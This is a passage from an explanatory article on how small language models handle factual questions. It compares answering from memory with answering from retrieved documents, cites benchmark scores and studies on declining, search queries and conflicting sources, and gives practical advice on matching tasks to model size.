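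Whether a small model declines therefore depends heavily on the request. Some chat models of 7B and 8B parameters usually decline when a user asks about an invented name, while coding models of the same size almost always invent the package that a user asks for. The questions in both studies didn't suggest that the model could decline, whereas the AA-Omniscience prompt encourages it to. Neither study included MiniCPM5-1B, and its rate of 1% was measured with that encouragement, so it is unclear how the model would answer a user who assumes that an invented thing exists.

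### Answering from documents

A model that declines to answer is safe but not much help, so the next step is to look the answer up. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues studied when this is worthwhile, using PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. Larger models did better mainly on the popular subjects. Retrieving documents helped most with the obscure ones, where a small model with documents could outperform a much larger one without them. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes reduced accuracy, because misleading documents led to wrong answers on questions the model could answer correctly without them. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only when a subject is obscure enough to need it.

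Recent small models answer questions far better from documents than from memory. MiniCPM5-2B scored 8% on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, and 59% on a test run by Artificial Analysis in which the model has to find and combine facts from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Ling 3.0 Tiny, which has about three times as many parameters, scored 9% and 60%. The tests use different questions, so the gap between 8% and 59% doesn't measure how much a document adds to any one answer. The scores do show that a model that answers few questions correctly from memory can still find many answers in a long text.

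Professional documents remain much harder. GDP.pdf, another of the tests, gives models long working documents like those an analyst might receive, and a reply passes only if it meets all the graders' criteria. MiniCPM5-2B passed 1% of the tasks and GPT-OSS 20B passed 2%. Many of the failed replies may have been partly right, but a user who needs a complete, correct answer could not have relied on them.

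The smallest models may not be able to use a document at all. In the French experiment with everyday knowledge, adding relevant text to the prompt did not raise a 125-million-parameter model's score above chance. A model has to learn to find answers in text, and this skill takes up some of the parameters that a developer might have hoped to save by storing facts outside the model.

Even a model that reads documents well needs to be able to decline to answer. Suppose that a search finds the right document for 80% of questions and that the model reads the answer correctly from it 90% of the time. It will then get 72% of all questions right. If it declines whenever the search fails, it will give false answers to 8% of all questions. If it makes up an answer instead, that share will be up to 28%.

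### Knowing what to search for

A model first has to recognise that it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a poorly calibrated model may search for things it knows and fail to search for things it doesn't. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know relatively little but decline often, may suit systems with search tools, because the software can treat each refusal as a signal to look something up. By the same reasoning, MiniCPM5-1B could be useful in such a system even though it answers almost nothing on its own. It would send nearly every hard question to the search engine, as a model with so few facts should.

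The model then has to write a good query, which takes knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand an acronym in context before it can search for it efficiently. If a user asks where the Gallagher brothers' band made its debut, a model that connects the Gallaghers with Oasis can search for "Oasis first concert". One that doesn't has to search for the brothers first, and may use a page about the wrong Gallaghers. A model can therefore look up a rare fact, such as Oasis's debut at the Boardwalk, but it still needs to know the common facts that lead to it.

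Small models do poorly when they have to find information themselves and then act on it. In 𝜏³-Banking, a model acts as a bank's customer support agent. It has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents and then carry out several steps to solve the customer's problem. Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-2B and Ling 3.0 Tiny each completed 21% of the tasks, and that the next best model in its comparison of small models, Granite 4.2 8B, completed 8%. Some of these failures must come from the later steps rather than the search, but the scores are well below the 59% and 60% that the first two models reached when given the documents.

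### Wrong, conflicting and irrelevant documents

A search can return a real document about the wrong thing. Dasu and colleagues describe a case in which MiniMax-M2.7, a 230B model, recommended a package called pywfm for reading files from an oscilloscope. That package exists, but it is an unrelated statistical tool from 2015. It would have passed a check that looked only for its name in the catalogue. In other replies, the models wrote ordinary working code and falsely claimed that it used the fictional item, which a catalogue check would also miss.

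Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots recognise an invented term, because the search finds nothing. They expect it to help less with rare, real terms, for which a search returns a few pages that may not answer the question. When they don't, the model still has to recognise that the pages are irrelevant and decline to answer. Search may also work less well outside English, where a missing page is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist. Hospitals and security agencies may not be able to send their questions to a search engine, and privacy is one of the main reasons for running a small model locally.

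When a document contradicts a model's memory, the model should follow whichever is more reliable, so it has to assess both. A model that assigns 95% probability to Oasis coming from Manchester should keep that answer when a web page gives London. A model with only a 20% chance of recalling the date of the band's first concert should accept the date in a reputable article. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models choose inconsistently, since rewording the question alone could change whether a model followed its memory or the document.

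A small model is probably less able than a large one to notice a false document, because it has fewer facts to compare with the text, and a forged or outdated page can be as fluent as an accurate one. Knowing fewer facts could also make it more likely to accept a correct document. Giving a small model a company's own checked manuals is therefore less risky than letting it read the open web.

### Matching the question to the model

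For common facts, such as the capital of Norway or the city that Oasis came from, a small model's memory is often good enough. Searching takes time and can bring in a bad document. If the answer matters, the user can check it by asking again in different words, though the model may repeat a common misconception.

Small models often give plausible but wrong answers about rare facts, such as founding years, minor officials, scholarly references and the names of software packages. The user should ask for a source document and open it, or check a package's name in the official catalogue before installing it. Declining to answer is usually the right response, even if a larger model could have answered correctly.

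A small model can be very useful when it works from documents the user has chosen and the task is limited. Finding a clause in a contract or summarising a report depends much less on stored facts than answering from memory does. The user should tell the model that the answer may not be in the documents, ask it to point to the passage it relied on, and then read that passage themselves. Models of this size still need checking when they work on a long professional document in which every detail counts.

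Causal advice needs more care, because giving the model a document solves only part of the problem. A small model can repeat well-known causal facts and copy a risk from a medical page, but the tests with unfamiliar variable names showed that, without special training, it is poor at working out what an intervention would do. If a patient's notes give recovery rates with and without a drug, the model may read both numbers correctly but overlook that doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients. The user can ask the model to list other possible explanations for the difference, but should leave the calculation to suitable software and the decision to someone who understands the case.
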